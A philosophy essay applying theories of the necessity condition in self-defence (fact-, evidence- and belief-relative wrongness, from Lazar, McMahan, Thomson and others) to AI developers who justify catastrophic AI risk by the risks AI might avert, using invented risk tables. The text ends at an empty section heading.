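# Should necessity be judged by the facts or by the evidence? The case of AI developers who rely on disputed risk estimates

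## The necessity condition and three ways to judge it

In ethics and law, the necessity condition allows someone to impose a harm or a risk to prevent other harm only if no less harmful alternative would serve well enough. Courts apply a version of it to people who plead self-defence, and philosophers apply it to war. Writers broadly agree on the rule in outline, but they agree much less on how to tell whether someone has met it. Some judge by the facts, whether or not anyone knew them, some by the evidence the person had, and some by what the person believed.

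The dispute bears on AI developers (the companies and other bodies that build the most capable AI systems) because some of their leaders present AI as a remedy for other dangers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that AI was coming. In October 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that the benefits of AI justify accepting some risks. Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, presents this as a reply to rival Anthropic's call for slower development. Altman did not extend his argument to "catastrophic risks", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*.

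Any argument that the world needs AI for its protection involves two quantities. AI risk is the probability of catastrophe that building advanced AI adds. Averted risk is the probability of catastrophe from other causes that advanced AI would remove. Estimates of both differ widely, so a developer can easily be wrong about whether the danger it creates is necessary.

### Necessity and proportionality

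Most of the theory comes from writing on self-defence. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar 2012) lists four conditions for justified self-defence that philosophers generally accept. The defender must face an unjustified threat, and there must be some ground for preferring the defender's interests to the attacker's. The force must also be proportionate to the threat and necessary to avert it.

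In its simplest form, this last condition holds that a defensive harm is necessary if and only if the defender cannot avert the threat by inflicting less harm. In Lazar's example, a defender can save his life only by killing his attacker or by breaking her leg, so he must break her leg.

Harms to different people do not count equally in judging which option does less harm. Suppose the defender can shoot the attacker in the arm or the leg, and a shot at the leg might also hit a bystander. Lazar holds that the defender should aim at the arm, even if that would hurt the attacker more than the leg shot would hurt the attacker and the bystander together. The less harmful option is therefore the one that does less morally weighted harm, meaning harm counted for more or less according to who suffers it and how it comes about. The law of armed conflict weights harms in an extreme way. Combatants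 choosing between targets of similar military value must choose the one that endangers civilians least, and harm to enemy soldiers does not count in the comparison.

Proportionality is the requirement that the harm averted be great enough to justify the harm imposed. In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan distinguishes it from necessity. To judge necessity, we compare the act with other means of avoiding the same harm, including negotiation and retreat, while to judge proportionality we compare it with doing nothing and letting the harm happen. If the only way to escape a vicious pinch is to kill the pincher, killing is necessary but disproportionate, and the victim must put up with the pinch. McMahan thinks that failing on proportionality may be the worse failure. Someone whose defence is proportionate but unnecessary had another way of avoiding the harm, whereas someone whose defence is necessary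 but disproportionate had no permissible option except to suffer it.

Lazar distinguishes necessity from proportionality slightly differently, because he includes doing nothing among the alternatives that matter for necessity. Suppose option A does no harm, and B, C and D do different amounts. Testing for proportionality means comparing each of B, C and D with A, while testing for necessity means comparing all six pairs of options, including those three. So whenever doing no harm is possible, an act that passes Lazar's test of necessity is also proportionate, but a proportionate act may still be unnecessary. For Lazar, killing the pincher is neither necessary nor proportionate.

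### Justified, excused and liable

An act is justified when the reasons for it were good enough that it was not wrong. It is excused when it was wrong but the agent is not to blame, or is less to blame. A person is liable to a harm when, through her own conduct, she has lost the right not to be harmed in that way.

These ideas lead to different verdicts in a case of McMahan's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) recounts. A homeowner has seen on the news that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's innocent identical twin, whose car has broken down nearby, rings her doorbell to ask to use the telephone. She reasonably and blamelessly mistakes him for the killer and aims her shotgun at him. She acts permissibly if we judge her by her evidence. But if we judge her by the facts, she is about to kill a harmless man, which is wrong, and she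 has at most an excuse.

Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether she is liable. Some base liability on blame, so she keeps her right not to be harmed because she is blameless. Others base it on moral responsibility for an unjust threat. On that view, the twin may shoot her to save himself because she chose to aim a gun at someone who had done nothing to lose his rights.

Most of the people whom AI risk threatens are in the twin's position. They have done nothing to forfeit their rights, so a developer cannot defend the risk by claiming that they are liable to it. The developer needs a lesser-evil justification, in which the victim's right survives but a sufficiently important good overrides it. The usual example is a runaway trolley heading for five people, which someone diverts onto a side track where it kills one workman. McMahan requires that the harm avoided be substantially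 greater than the harm done, and that the harm done be necessary to avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a widely shared view that the victims also keep a claim to compensation, though that claim would be worth little after a catastrophe. The developer's position is easier in one respect than that of the person at the switch, because the people exposed to AI risk are also exposed to the dangers that AI might remove, whereas the workman gains nothing from the diversion.

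### Wrong by the facts, by the evidence or by belief

The vocabulary for the dispute comes from Derek Parfit's *On What Matters*. The Philosophers' Magazine quotes his definitions, which all use an "ordinary" sense of "wrong". Parfit doesn't explain this sense, but it means roughly "mustn't be done".

- An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense for someone who knew every morally relevant fact.
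- An act is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that things are as the available evidence gives the agent decisive reason to think.
- An act is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that things are as the agent takes them to be.

In the belief-relative sense, the relevant beliefs are about the facts. Parfit has a separate term for acting against one's own moral convictions. A belief-relative standard would therefore not help a developer that thought the deaths of strangers unimportant, but it might greatly help one that sincerely thought its system harmless.

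Parfit illustrates the definitions with six cases of a doctor treating a patient, which the blog post *Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011) summarises. The cases cover every way the three senses can conflict. The treatment is wrong in a given sense if the matching column shows it killing the patient.

| Case | The doctor believes it will | The evidence indicates it will | In fact it |
|---|---|---|---|
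| 1 | save | kill | kills |
| 2 | kill | save | saves |
| 3 | save | kill | saves |
| 4 | kill | save | kills |
| 5 | save | save | kills |
| 6 | kill | kill | saves |

The patient in case 3 survives even though the doctor is reckless, while the doctor in case 5 is careful but unlucky. Parfit links blame to the belief-relative sense, so the doctors to blame are those in cases 2, 4 and 6, who mean to murder their patients. It also follows that the doctor whose attempt fails in case 2 is as blameworthy as the one who succeeds in case 4.

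An article in The Philosophers' Magazine considers a rival proposal, on which "wrong" has only one sense and speakers vary what they take as given, such as all the facts or only what the agent believes. The proposal runs into trouble when an act is judged given only some of the facts. A promise creates a duty if it was made freely but may not if it was extorted, so nobody can say what a person ought to do given only that she promised. The article doesn't find a satisfactory solution. For necessity, the choice of wording matters less than it may seem, because the same three questions remain either way and can have different answers. Parfit wanted to keep all three senses because he thought people who use only some of them will disagree needlessly. Keeping all three works well for describing an act afterwards, but a rule about what someone may do has to give one answer, so the person applying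 it must choose among them.

Lazar gives an example in which the choice of standard determines whether a killing was necessary. An attacker threatens a defender's life. The defender can shoot her dead or press a hidden button under his desk that will raise an impenetrable barrier between them. He does not know about the button, and nobody could expect him to. He shoots. The killing was unnecessary judged by all the facts, because the button would have saved him without harming anyone, but necessary judged by what a reasonable person in his place could have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the second view of a similar case, in which a victim could escape through a hidden trapdoor. It holds that an escape route is not an available alternative if the victim has no evidence of it.

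Judging by the evidence and judging by belief give different answers if the story changes slightly. Suppose a colleague had shown the defender the button that morning and demonstrated the barrier, but the defender had dismissed the demonstration as a trick. When the attacker comes, the defender sincerely believes that shooting is his only chance. The killing is still necessary according to his beliefs, but no longer necessary according to the evidence.

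### A developer with three options

Suppose a developer has three options, and the following invented numbers apply. If it does nothing, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe from other causes. A fast programme of AI development would cut that chance to 4% but add a 3% risk of catastrophe from AI. A slow programme would cut it to 6% and add a 0.5% risk from AI.

| Option | Catastrophe from other causes | Averted risk | AI risk | Total risk |
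|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | none | none | 10% |
| Fast programme | 4% | 6 points | 3% | 7% |
| Slow programme | 6% | 4 points | 0.5% | 6.5% |

The totals add the two risks; allowing for the chance that both catastrophes occur would change them by little more than a tenth of a point. The proportionality test compares each programme with doing nothing. The fast programme averts 6 points of risk and adds 3 points of AI risk, while the slow programme averts 4 and adds half a point. The necessity test also requires comparing the programmes with each other. The fast programme averts 2 points more than the slow one but adds 2.5 points more AI risk.

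The simple necessity condition does not quite fit this choice, because it assumes that every option would avert the threat, and neither programme removes the danger completely. On McMahan's account, an act can be unnecessary if an alternative with a slightly lower chance of success would do much less expected harm to bystanders. Lazar's full definition likewise weighs the extra risk an option imposes against the extra protection it gives. Many philosophers also hold that causing a harm is harder to justify than allowing one. On that view, a given amount of AI risk would count for more in this comparison than the same amount of risk from elsewhere.

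Real arguments about AI have the same structure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI "could remove or reduce many other risks to our survival", and that every path open to the world is risky. He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He supposes that people now alive would live another 40 years on average without it and, thanks to rejuvenation medicine, another 1,400 if they survive the launch. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

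That figure comes from a comparison with doing nothing, so it bears on proportionality but does not settle necessity. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting, during which safety research lowers the AI risk while people keep dying of other causes. In this second model, it is often best to launch immediately if the initial risk is low and to wait, usually for less than ten years, if it is higher. Launching now can therefore be much better than never launching and still be worse than launching later. Bostrom compares the decision to a heart patient's choice about a dangerous operation. The comparison is weak on the point that matters most for a developer, because the patient accepts the risk for himself while the developer imposes it on other people.

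The three standards can give three verdicts on the invented case because each uses a different set of figures. Suppose the table shows what the available evidence supports, but the developer is convinced that the fast programme carries an AI risk of only 1%. It then believes that choosing the fast programme over the slow one adds half a point of AI risk and averts 2 points of other risk. The facts may differ from both the evidence and the developer's beliefs. An undiscovered safety technique might give all the protection of the fast programme with almost no AI risk, which would make it equivalent to the button under the desk. The slow programme might also fail for reasons that nobody could have foreseen.

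It is also unclear what the facts about probability are. Lazar notes that both objective and subjective theories of probability are plausible. If chances are objective features of the world, AI risk has a true figure, which the developer and its critics may all have missed. If they are not, the only relevant fact may be whether the catastrophe would happen, in which case every probability in a fact-relative version of the table would be either 0% or 100%.

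Small errors could change the outcome. If the other figures stay fixed and every point of risk counts equally, the fast programme's extra AI risk equals its extra protection when its AI risk is 2.5%, half a percentage point below the figure in the table.

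## Necessity judged by the facts

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of the philosophical debate about self-defence has concerned what is permissible given all the facts, known or not. Lazar regards Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Self-Defense* (1991) as the most prominent statement of this fact-relative view.

### Rights that do not depend on anyone's beliefs

Thomson starts with a man who has long hated you and drives a truck at you across a meadow, turning whenever you turn. You cannot outrun it, but you have an antitank gun. Thomson holds that blowing up the truck with the driver inside is permissible, not merely excusable. But if you could stop him by waving the gun and shouting a threat, you would have to do that instead.

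In a second version, a villain has injected the driver with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The driver is blameless, but Thomson thinks you may still blow up the truck. She takes the same view of a man whom a villain pushes off a cliff above your house. He will crush you unless you shift your awning, which will send him to his death on the road below. Since this man isn't doing anything, neither blame nor action can explain why you may kill him. Thomson's explanation is that each of these people will violate your right not to be killed unless you kill him, and so he has no right, in the circumstances, that you not kill him. A bystander with no part in the danger keeps that right, so if a runaway trolley is heading for you alone, you may not turn it onto him.

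This explanation does not depend on what you believe. Thomson defends a related point with the case of Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson holds that he may give it to her because she needs it to live, although he is gravely at fault if he does. She is arguing against the idea that a bad intention can make an act impermissible. But if Alfred also had good evidence that the substance was poison, it is hard to see why that evidence should make any more difference than his intention.

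In all of these stories, the attacker will certainly kill. Thomson expressly leaves open the cases where he will only probably kill, and extending her account to cases where the defender is mistaken takes a further step. Someone who merely seems to be attacking is not about to violate anybody's right, so on Thomson's account that person has lost no rights.

### The argument from ignorance

McMahan (2005), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, reaches the same conclusion by asking how a false belief could justify an act that would be wrong without it. The following argument combines his reasoning with Thomson's account of rights.

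1. The act would be wrong if the agent knew the truth.
2. The agent's ignorance cannot remove another person's right not to be harmed, or create a reason to harm her.
3. So the act is wrong, although the agent may be fully excused.

Few people would dispute the first premise in the cases that matter here, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone, so the argument depends on the second premise. For example, someone who knows the combination of a safe would be wrong to blow it open to reach the medicine inside, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't know the combination would be wrong to do so.

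One could resist that premise by saying that the limits of rights depend on what people can foresee. Jonathan Quong holds a view of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On his view, nobody has a right against other people's careful driving, because the practice benefits people enough to justify its risks. If so, a careful driver who loses control through no fault of her own has not ignored anyone's rights, even if she kills someone.

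The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff resists it differently. In *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, he argues that culpable attackers forfeit some of their rights against unnecessary force. He thinks using such force on them would still be unjustified, because defenders have a duty to take fair precautions. McMahan disagrees in *The Limits of Self-Defense*. He imagines a woman who could retreat from a would-be murderer at no risk and call the police, but stays and kills him. McMahan thinks she wrongs him, because nobody can be liable to a harm that serves no purpose. This dispute hardly affects AI developers, since it concerns culpable attackers, and Steinhoff accepts that even innocent attackers keep their right against unnecessary force.

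### The empty chamber and the actor's gun

McMahan tests the argument on two cases from the legal theorist Kimberly Ferzan. In Roulette, an attacker loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the chambers, points the gun at the defender's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. The defender kills her, and the chamber the hammer would have struck turns out to have been empty. In Drama, the defender reasonably believes that a woman is about to shoot him and kills her, but she is an actor in a play and her gun is unloaded.

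McMahan observes that we tend to call the killing justified in Roulette but not in Drama. Yet the defender makes a similar mistake in both, since he kills someone who was not going to harm him. Ferzan separates the cases by the attacker's culpability. McMahan replies with a variant of Roulette in which a villain has deceived both people. The woman thinks she is helping with a psychology experiment on altruism, in which she must point a gun loaded with a blank at a man who will pretend to be terrified. The man has good reason to think that she is a psychopath who forces strangers to play Russian roulette. The round is live, but again it is not in the chamber that the hammer would strike. This woman is as innocent as the actor in Drama, but the man cannot distinguish her from the woman in the original Roulette, so a law that permits him to shoot in one case must also permit it in the other.

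McMahan therefore concludes that in both Roulette and Drama the killing is unjustified but the defender is fully excused. He admits that this sounds absurd in Roulette, because nobody thinks that a person with a gun to his head should wait to find out where the bullet is. But he thinks it sounds just as absurd to say that killing someone who threatens nobody is justifiable. He responds by separating what is permissible from what is reasonable. Before he shoots, the defender can know only that shooting is reasonable, and McMahan thinks the law should encourage him to do it. Whether shooting is also permissible depends on whether the chamber is loaded. If it was empty, the defender acted wrongly, but we should think no worse of him than if it had been loaded.

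The verdict is more convincing in Drama, where a blameless person dies. In Roulette, some of our reluctance to call the killing wrong probably comes from feeling that the attacker brought it on herself. That feeling is about whether she has a complaint, not whether anyone needed to kill her.

### When others may step in

Whether the defender was justified or fully excused matters a good deal to third parties, even if McMahan would judge him the same way in both cases. Suppose a stagehand sees the defender in Drama take aim and knows that the actor's gun is unloaded. Steinhoff (2013), in *Helen Frowe's "Practical Account of Self-Defence"*, argues that a fact-relative rule guides the stagehand as well as the defender. Because the rule classes the killing as impermissible, third parties can tell that they may normally intervene to save the actor, and the police can tell that they may have to.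 The police are not supposed to interfere with people who are acting permissibly.

Thomson's theory supports this. She holds that an "entirely impersonal fact" permits self-defence, namely that the attacker will otherwise violate someone's right, so in general anyone in a position to help may act on it. She thinks this fact is also why the attacker may not fight back.

The philosopher Helen Frowe, whom Steinhoff criticizes, judges the defender's permission by his reasonable beliefs but judges liability by the facts. She could therefore answer that the stagehand may protect the actor because the actor is not liable to be killed. Steinhoff replies that the actor's lack of liability does not settle the matter, because Frowe also accepts that it can be permissible to kill people who are not liable, for instance for the sake of a greater good. The stagehand would still have to know whether the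 defender was acting permissibly. Steinhoff's reply applies directly to AI developers, since they too need a lesser-evil justification.

Third parties are not permitted to use every means of stopping an act, even when it is wrong by the facts. McMahan considers a version of Roulette in which an onlooker knows that the gun holds only a blank and can save the attacker only by killing the defender. He thinks the onlooker must not do it, because once the defender begins to act, one of the two must die, and the attacker is culpably responsible for that. In the case of the woman who could have retreated, McMahan thinks a third party may strike the gun from her hand, even if this injures the hand, so long as she can then escape, but may not kill her to save her attacker. If the attacker had made an understandable mistake and she knew it, however, McMahan thinks she would be the more responsible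 of the two, and the third party could go further.

Most people exposed to AI risk bear little or no responsibility for it, so considerations like these would not weaken their claim to protection. The harder problem is that Steinhoff's argument depends on the stagehand knowing what the defender does not. A government that merely estimates AI risk differently from a developer may be no closer to the facts. A rule that permits it to intervene if the developer is actually wrong will not help it decide whether to intervene.

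### The route to pacifism

In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar argues that a fact-relative necessity condition would rule out almost all killing in self-defence. A defender who can shoot an attacker dead could almost always disable her instead, with a shot at exactly the right place and angle. A defender who kills would therefore rarely have more than an excuse. Lazar calls this "a very short route to pacifism". He allows that the fact-relative standard may be valid in its own way, but concludes that anyone who thinks lethal defence is sometimes justified must mainly be using an evidence-relative standard, at least for necessity.

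McMahan replies with an example from *Star Trek*, in which Mr Spock can harmlessly subdue an assailant by applying a "Vulcan grip" to the shoulder. Suppose this technique had always worked for human beings too, but nobody had discovered it. McMahan says it would be a mistake to conclude that self-defence against unarmed assailants had seldom been necessary. He thinks there is a clear sense in which defence can be necessary even though an alternative exists, if the defender does not know about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that an expert karate chop that would knock the attacker out is not an alternative for a victim who cannot perform it.

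A fact-relative theory can exclude the karate chop, and probably the perfectly aimed shot, without changing its test, because a defender's lack of skill is itself a fact. But the button under the desk, from Lazar's earlier example, requires no skill, only the knowledge that it is there. The theory can exclude it only if the defender's knowledge limits which options count. McMahan seems willing to accept this, because he distinguishes needless defence against a real threat from defence against a nonexistent threat, and he uses the Vulcan grip example only for the first. In the resulting mixed test, the defender's knowledge determines which options count, and the facts determine what each would do.

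The mixed test still gives odd results when the defender knows all his options but not their outcomes. In another of Lazar's cases, a defender shoots an attacker in the leg to spare her life, but the bullet severs an artery and she bleeds to death. Had he shot her in the head, the bullet would have lodged safely in her skull. In a third case, he throws a grenade at an attacker standing next to a bystander, when he could have used a rifle that endangered only the attacker. By a fluke, the attacker's body blocks the blast and both people survive. Judged by the facts, the careful leg shot was unnecessary and the reckless grenade was necessary. The alternatives can't be dismissed as unavailable, since the defender knew he could have aimed elsewhere or used the other weapon.

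An AI developer can use McMahan's reply only in some cases. A safety technique that nobody has discovered is like the Vulcan grip, so its existence would not make a risky programme unnecessary. But a slower programme that the developer considered and rejected was available. If it would in fact have given enough protection at less risk, the faster programme was unnecessary by the facts, however strongly the evidence favoured it.

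### Recipes and penal codes

Frowe objects, in a passage Steinhoff quotes at length, that the fact-relative view gives no practical guidance. She argues that a victim should be able to use an account of permissible defence to work out in advance what he may do. If his permission depends on whether the person in front of him is a murderer or an actor, and he cannot tell which, he cannot know what he may do. Frowe therefore rejects any account on which his permissions differ between situations that look the same to him.

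Steinhoff replies that by this reasoning recipes could not guide cooks. A recipe that calls for three cups of flour requires different actions in two kitchens that look the same to the cook if one flour jar holds a convincing imitation, yet cooks still manage to follow recipes. Most penal codes and the laws of armed conflict are also written in factual terms. Medical teachers tell students to inject 100 milligrams of a drug, and it would be strange if they said "what appears to be" 100 milligrams, as though the real dose did not matter. Steinhoff argues that if people can act only on appearances, adding "what appears to be" to a rule does not change what they do.

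He adds that Denmark, Germany, Liechtenstein and Sweden already apply a fact-relative rule to self-defence. Their law does not treat force against a merely apparent attacker as justified, although it can excuse the person who uses it. Two features make the rule easier to follow. Their test is whether the force was needed to repel an attack, which is easier to know than whether the victim would otherwise have died, and the German and Swedish courts interpret "necessary" leniently. Steinhoff also points out that Frowe's own view faces the same problem, because she requires the victim's belief to be reasonable, and people can be wrong about whether their beliefs are reasonable.

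Steinhoff shows that people can follow rules about facts, but the recipe works because cooks are nearly always right about flour. The recipe would not help a cook who thought there was a 40% chance that the jar held plaster. Similarly, a rule that permits force against real attackers does not settle how confident a defender must be that the attack is real. Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, notes that defence always comes before the act it is meant to prevent, and that the large literature on the subject contains almost nothing about how probable that act must be. McMahan in effect accepts this difficulty, because his distinction between the permissible and the reasonable leaves the decision itself to a standard of reasonableness. The difficulty grows when there are three options and the evidence favours one that is certainly not the best.

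A developer is in a worse position than the uncertain cook. It could accept a rule that it may build a system only if the system will in fact prevent more harm than it causes and nothing less harmful would suffice. But it would still have to estimate whether those conditions held, and all the disagreement would be about that estimate.

### Risks of nought or one

AI developers justify themselves by comparing risks, which may not be facts in the same sense as the facts about bullets and buttons in the earlier cases. McMahan explains that Ferzan follows the legal theorists Hurd and Moore in holding that every objective chance of harm is either 0 or 1. On this view, when the attacker in Roulette squeezes the trigger, the bullet is either in line with the hammer or it is not, and the figure of one in six measures only the defender's ignorance.

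McMahan agrees with Ferzan that justifying the killing in Roulette as a fair way of distributing a risk the attacker created still relies on the defender's ignorance, which it relabels as risk. He doubts that quantum physics can help. Even if some events are truly undetermined, he thinks this indeterminacy is unlikely to affect revolvers. If it did, the defender might, strangely, be justified if he killed the attacker before she spun the chambers but merely excused if he killed her afterwards.

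One could also treat the risk of an act as the frequency with which acts of that type cause harm. This would bring the fact-relative view closer to the common-sense judgment that grenades are generally more dangerous to bystanders than single shots. Lazar admits that this involves a sleight of hand, because if the defender threw the same grenade in exactly the same way, with everyone standing in the same place, the result would presumably be the same every time. A general description of the act gives an intermediate risk, while a complete one gives 0 or 1, and Lazar does not know how to choose the level of detail without being arbitrary. The choice is even harder for AI. "Deploying new software" is nearly always harmless, but that description leaves out what worries people about advanced AI. If the act is instead described as "deploying the first system more capable than its makers", the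 worry is included, but there are no earlier cases from which to calculate a frequency.

Thomson herself has used a probability to explain why a third party may turn a trolley away from five people and onto one. She mentions, with some diffidence, her earlier suggestion that deciding in advance to turn the trolley would improve the prospects of all six. A developer could similarly argue that launching advanced AI improves everyone's prospects. But the six people's prospects are equal only while nobody knows who will be standing where. Someone who knew all the facts would see from the start which of them the decision would kill.

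### A developer's gamble

Suppose that every chance really is 0 or 1, and that a catastrophe from AI would be exactly as bad as one from another cause. A developer deciding whether to launch an advanced system must then be in one of four situations, though it cannot tell which.

| Without the launch | With the launch | The launch, judged by the facts |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | No catastrophe | Permissible, because it endangers nobody |
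| Catastrophe from another cause | No catastrophe | Permissible, because it saves people and endangers nobody |
| No catastrophe | Catastrophe from AI | Wrong, because it kills people who would have lived |
| Catastrophe from another cause | Catastrophe from AI | Wrong, because it kills people and saves nobody |

In these situations, the developer never accepts a smaller evil to prevent a greater one. The launch is either harmless, in which case it needs no defence, or disastrous, in which case it cannot be defended. The necessity condition therefore plays no role, because the trade-off between AI risk and averted risk exists only in people's estimates. There would be a real trade-off if the two catastrophes differed in size, or if the world contained objective chances between 0 and 1.

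If the gamble turns out badly, the launch was wrong on the fact-relative view, even if all the evidence favoured it. A developer that took every reasonable care has a full excuse but no justification, and the victims still have a complaint because they were wronged. On McMahan's account of liability, the developer may also have to bear costs for their sake, such as losing its system while it can still be stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view through a conscientious driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control. Her driving was permissible on her evidence but impermissible on the facts, and she knew that driving was risky, so it is fairer for her to bear the cost than for the person in her path. A developer that publicly discusses the chance of catastrophe knows at least as well as the driver that it is taking a risk.

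Quong would resist this conclusion. He holds that people become liable by treating others as if they lacked rights they in fact have, and a developer that pleads the lesser evil does not deny anyone's rights. David Clark objects that Quong's account then implausibly spares from liability everyone who is merely mistaken about what the lesser evil is.

McMahan does allow that such victims may be wronged to different degrees. He imagines a rescuer who can protect a group of people only by causing a smaller harm, which will fall either on some of that group or on outsiders who were never in danger. He thinks victims within the group are wronged less, because each stood to benefit from the rescue. Most people exposed to AI risk are in a similar position, if advanced AI would protect them from other dangers. But McMahan is counting expected benefits, and judged by the facts alone, someone who would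 have lived if AI had not killed them never stood to gain anything.

A gamble that turns out well is a harder case for the view. At the end of his article, McMahan asks what happens in Roulette if the defender does nothing. The attacker pulls the trigger on an empty chamber, so on the strict view of probability there was no risk. She frightened the defender and forced a terrible choice on him, but that does not seem to be the main thing wrong with what she did. Some proponents of the fact-relative view accept that she otherwise did nothing wrong and merely showed herself to be a bad person. McMahan finds this hard to believe, and suggests that her act was wrong because of her intention. Thomson could not agree, since she holds that intention is irrelevant to what people may do.

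McMahan's suggestion would not cover a reckless developer, because such a developer does not intend to expose anyone to death and may sincerely intend to save lives. Suppose it launches a system despite strong evidence of a 30% chance of catastrophe, and nothing goes wrong. On the strict view, it imposed no risk and did nothing that needed justifying. To say that it still acted wrongly, we would have to appeal to the evidence it disregarded, which is irrelevant on the fact-relative view. The good outcome also would not show that the launch had been necessary. People would know that the system had not killed them, but they might never learn whether something else would have killed them if it had not been launched.

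## Necessity judged by the evidence

On an evidence-relative view, a developer acts wrongly if it launches a system despite strong evidence of a 30% chance of catastrophe, even if nothing goes wrong. A developer whose evidence strongly favoured launching may have been justified, not merely excused, even if the launch ends badly. Lazar develops such a necessity condition in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, starting with the simple condition and revising it whenever it gives the wrong answer in a case.

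### How Lazar builds his definition

The simple condition counts only harm to the attacker. Criminal statutes have good reason to do the same, because self-defence in law answers a charge of harming that person. Lazar thinks moral philosophy must also count harm to others, such as a bystander whom the defender can spare by shooting at the attacker's arm instead of her leg. Proportionality doesn't always rule out the leg shot, he argues, because the attacker might be threatening ten people instead of one. Risking harm to one bystander might be proportionate to saving ten lives, but it would still be unnecessary if the arm shot would save them too. So the definition has to cover morally weighted harm to everyone.

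Lazar next revises the definition to deal with luck and ignorance. In the cases described earlier, a careful shot to the leg happened to kill and a reckless grenade happened to hurt nobody. Comparing risks of harm instead of actual harms gives the right answer in both, because leg shots are normally less dangerous than head shots and grenades more dangerous than rifles. But it does not help the defender who shoots because he doesn't know about the button under his desk, since pressing it would have risked less harm whether he knew about it or not. Lazar therefore adds a clause about evidence, so that a harm is necessary if and only if a reasonable agent with the defender's evidence could not avert the threat by risking less morally weighted harm. He leaves open what makes an agent reasonable and when evidence counts as available.

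Lazar also uses this clause to avoid the route to pacifism. The clause may seem too weak to do this, because everyone knows that there is usually some way to stop an attacker without killing her. Lazar replies that a defender can know this in general without knowing how to do it in the case at hand. Similarly, a developer may be confident that there is a safer way to build its system without knowing what that way is, but the developer may be able to wait while people look for it.

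The last and largest change concerns how likely each option is to work, which the definition has so far ignored. Suppose shooting the attacker dead has a 0.9 chance of saving the defender, while disarming her, which would break one of her ribs, has a 0.5 chance. The definition requires the defender to disarm her, because disarming could avert the threat and risks less harm. It would require this even if the chance were 0.1, so it gives no weight to the defender's interests.

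Lazar considers two repairs. The first requires the defender to choose the least harmful option that meets a minimum chance of success, but any particular minimum would be arbitrary. The second lets the defender seek the best chance of survival that proportionality allows, and forbids a harm only if a less harmful option would give an equal or better chance. The law of armed conflict has a similar structure, because combatants must first exclude targets where the harm to civilians would be excessive, and then look for the least harmful of the rest.

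The second repair fails if disarming has a 0.85 chance of success, because the defender could then kill his attacker for an extra 0.05 chance of success. It also fails if the defender is protecting another person as well as himself and the attacker will use a bystander as a shield if the defender shoots. With two lives at stake, shooting may be proportionate, so the repair would permit it for even a tiny gain in the chance of success. Replacing "equal" with "similar" creates a new threshold where the same problem arises.

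Lazar therefore gives up thresholds. In his final definition, a harm is necessary if and only if a reasonable agent with the defender's evidence would judge that, compared with each less harmful alternative, the extra risk it averts justifies the extra risk of morally weighted harm it imposes. If killing the attacker has a 0.9 chance of saving the defender's life and breaking the attacker's rib has a 0.5 chance, the agent must judge whether the extra 0.4 chance justifies killing the attacker instead of breaking her rib.

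He illustrates the test by giving each option two numbers, the harm it inflicts and the harm it averts. An option of [15, 14] fails against one of [10, 10] because it inflicts five more units of harm but averts only four more. One unit of harm therefore serves no purpose, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by "unnecessary".

More than one option can pass the necessity test. In another example, the defender can shoot the attacker, behead her with a samurai sword, or disarm her by breaking her arm. Shooting is the most likely to succeed, and the other two have the same, lower chance of success. Beheading fails the test because disarming is just as likely to work and does less harm. Shooting and disarming both pass, so a defender who is reluctant to kill may choose to disarm her and accept a lower chance of survival.

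### The developer's table again

Lazar wrote his definition for self-defence, but a developer needs a lesser-evil justification. Lazar thinks such a justification probably has to pass the same test, and that passing it may be enough. He also argues that harm to a person counts for more when she may not be liable to it. Nearly everyone whom AI risk threatens has done nothing to become liable, so a developer has no grounds for discounting harm to them.

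The table below applies the test to the invented figures given earlier. The last row changes one figure, assuming that the slow programme would leave an 8% chance of catastrophe from other causes instead of 6%.

| Comparison | Extra AI risk | Extra risk averted | Result with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast programme with doing nothing | 3 points | 6 points | Passes |
| Slow programme with doing nothing | 0.5 points | 4 points | Passes |
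| Fast programme with slow programme | 2.5 points | 2 points | Fails |
| Fast programme with a less effective slow programme | 2.5 points | 4 points | Passes |

On the original figures, the fast programme is proportionate but unnecessary. It would become necessary if the slow programme protected people less well, even though the fast programme would be no safer than before.

The results can change if AI risk counts for more than other risk. In the last row, the fast programme is necessary only if a point of AI risk counts for no more than 1.6 points of other risk. It is proportionate, compared with doing nothing, up to a weight of 2. At a weight of 1.8, it would again be proportionate but unnecessary.

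With equal weights and the less effective slow programme, both programmes pass the test. The fast one leaves a total risk of 7% and the slow one 8.5%, but the developer may choose either, because the test limits the harm people may do and does not require them to provide as much protection as they can. That seems right for a defender who is risking only his own life. A developer that chose the slow programme would leave other people exposed to extra danger, but the test permits this, so any duty to choose the fast one would have to come from another principle, such as a duty to rescue.

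An act can also pass the necessity test but fail the proportionality test when every option does harm. Lazar imagines a defender who is standing on a pressure pad when an attacker is about to break his wrist. If he keeps his foot there, a dart will kill the attacker, and if he lifts it, another dart will put her in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot passes the necessity test, because it is the less harmful of his two options and protects his wrist equally well. But a year in hospital is out of proportion to a broken wrist. Lazar concludes that the defender should lift his foot as the lesser evil, though he cannot justify doing so as self-defence. A developer that has already released a dangerous system could face a similar choice if both recalling the system and leaving it in use would endanger people. Recalling it might be right even if releasing it was never justified.

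### Drugs and mineshafts

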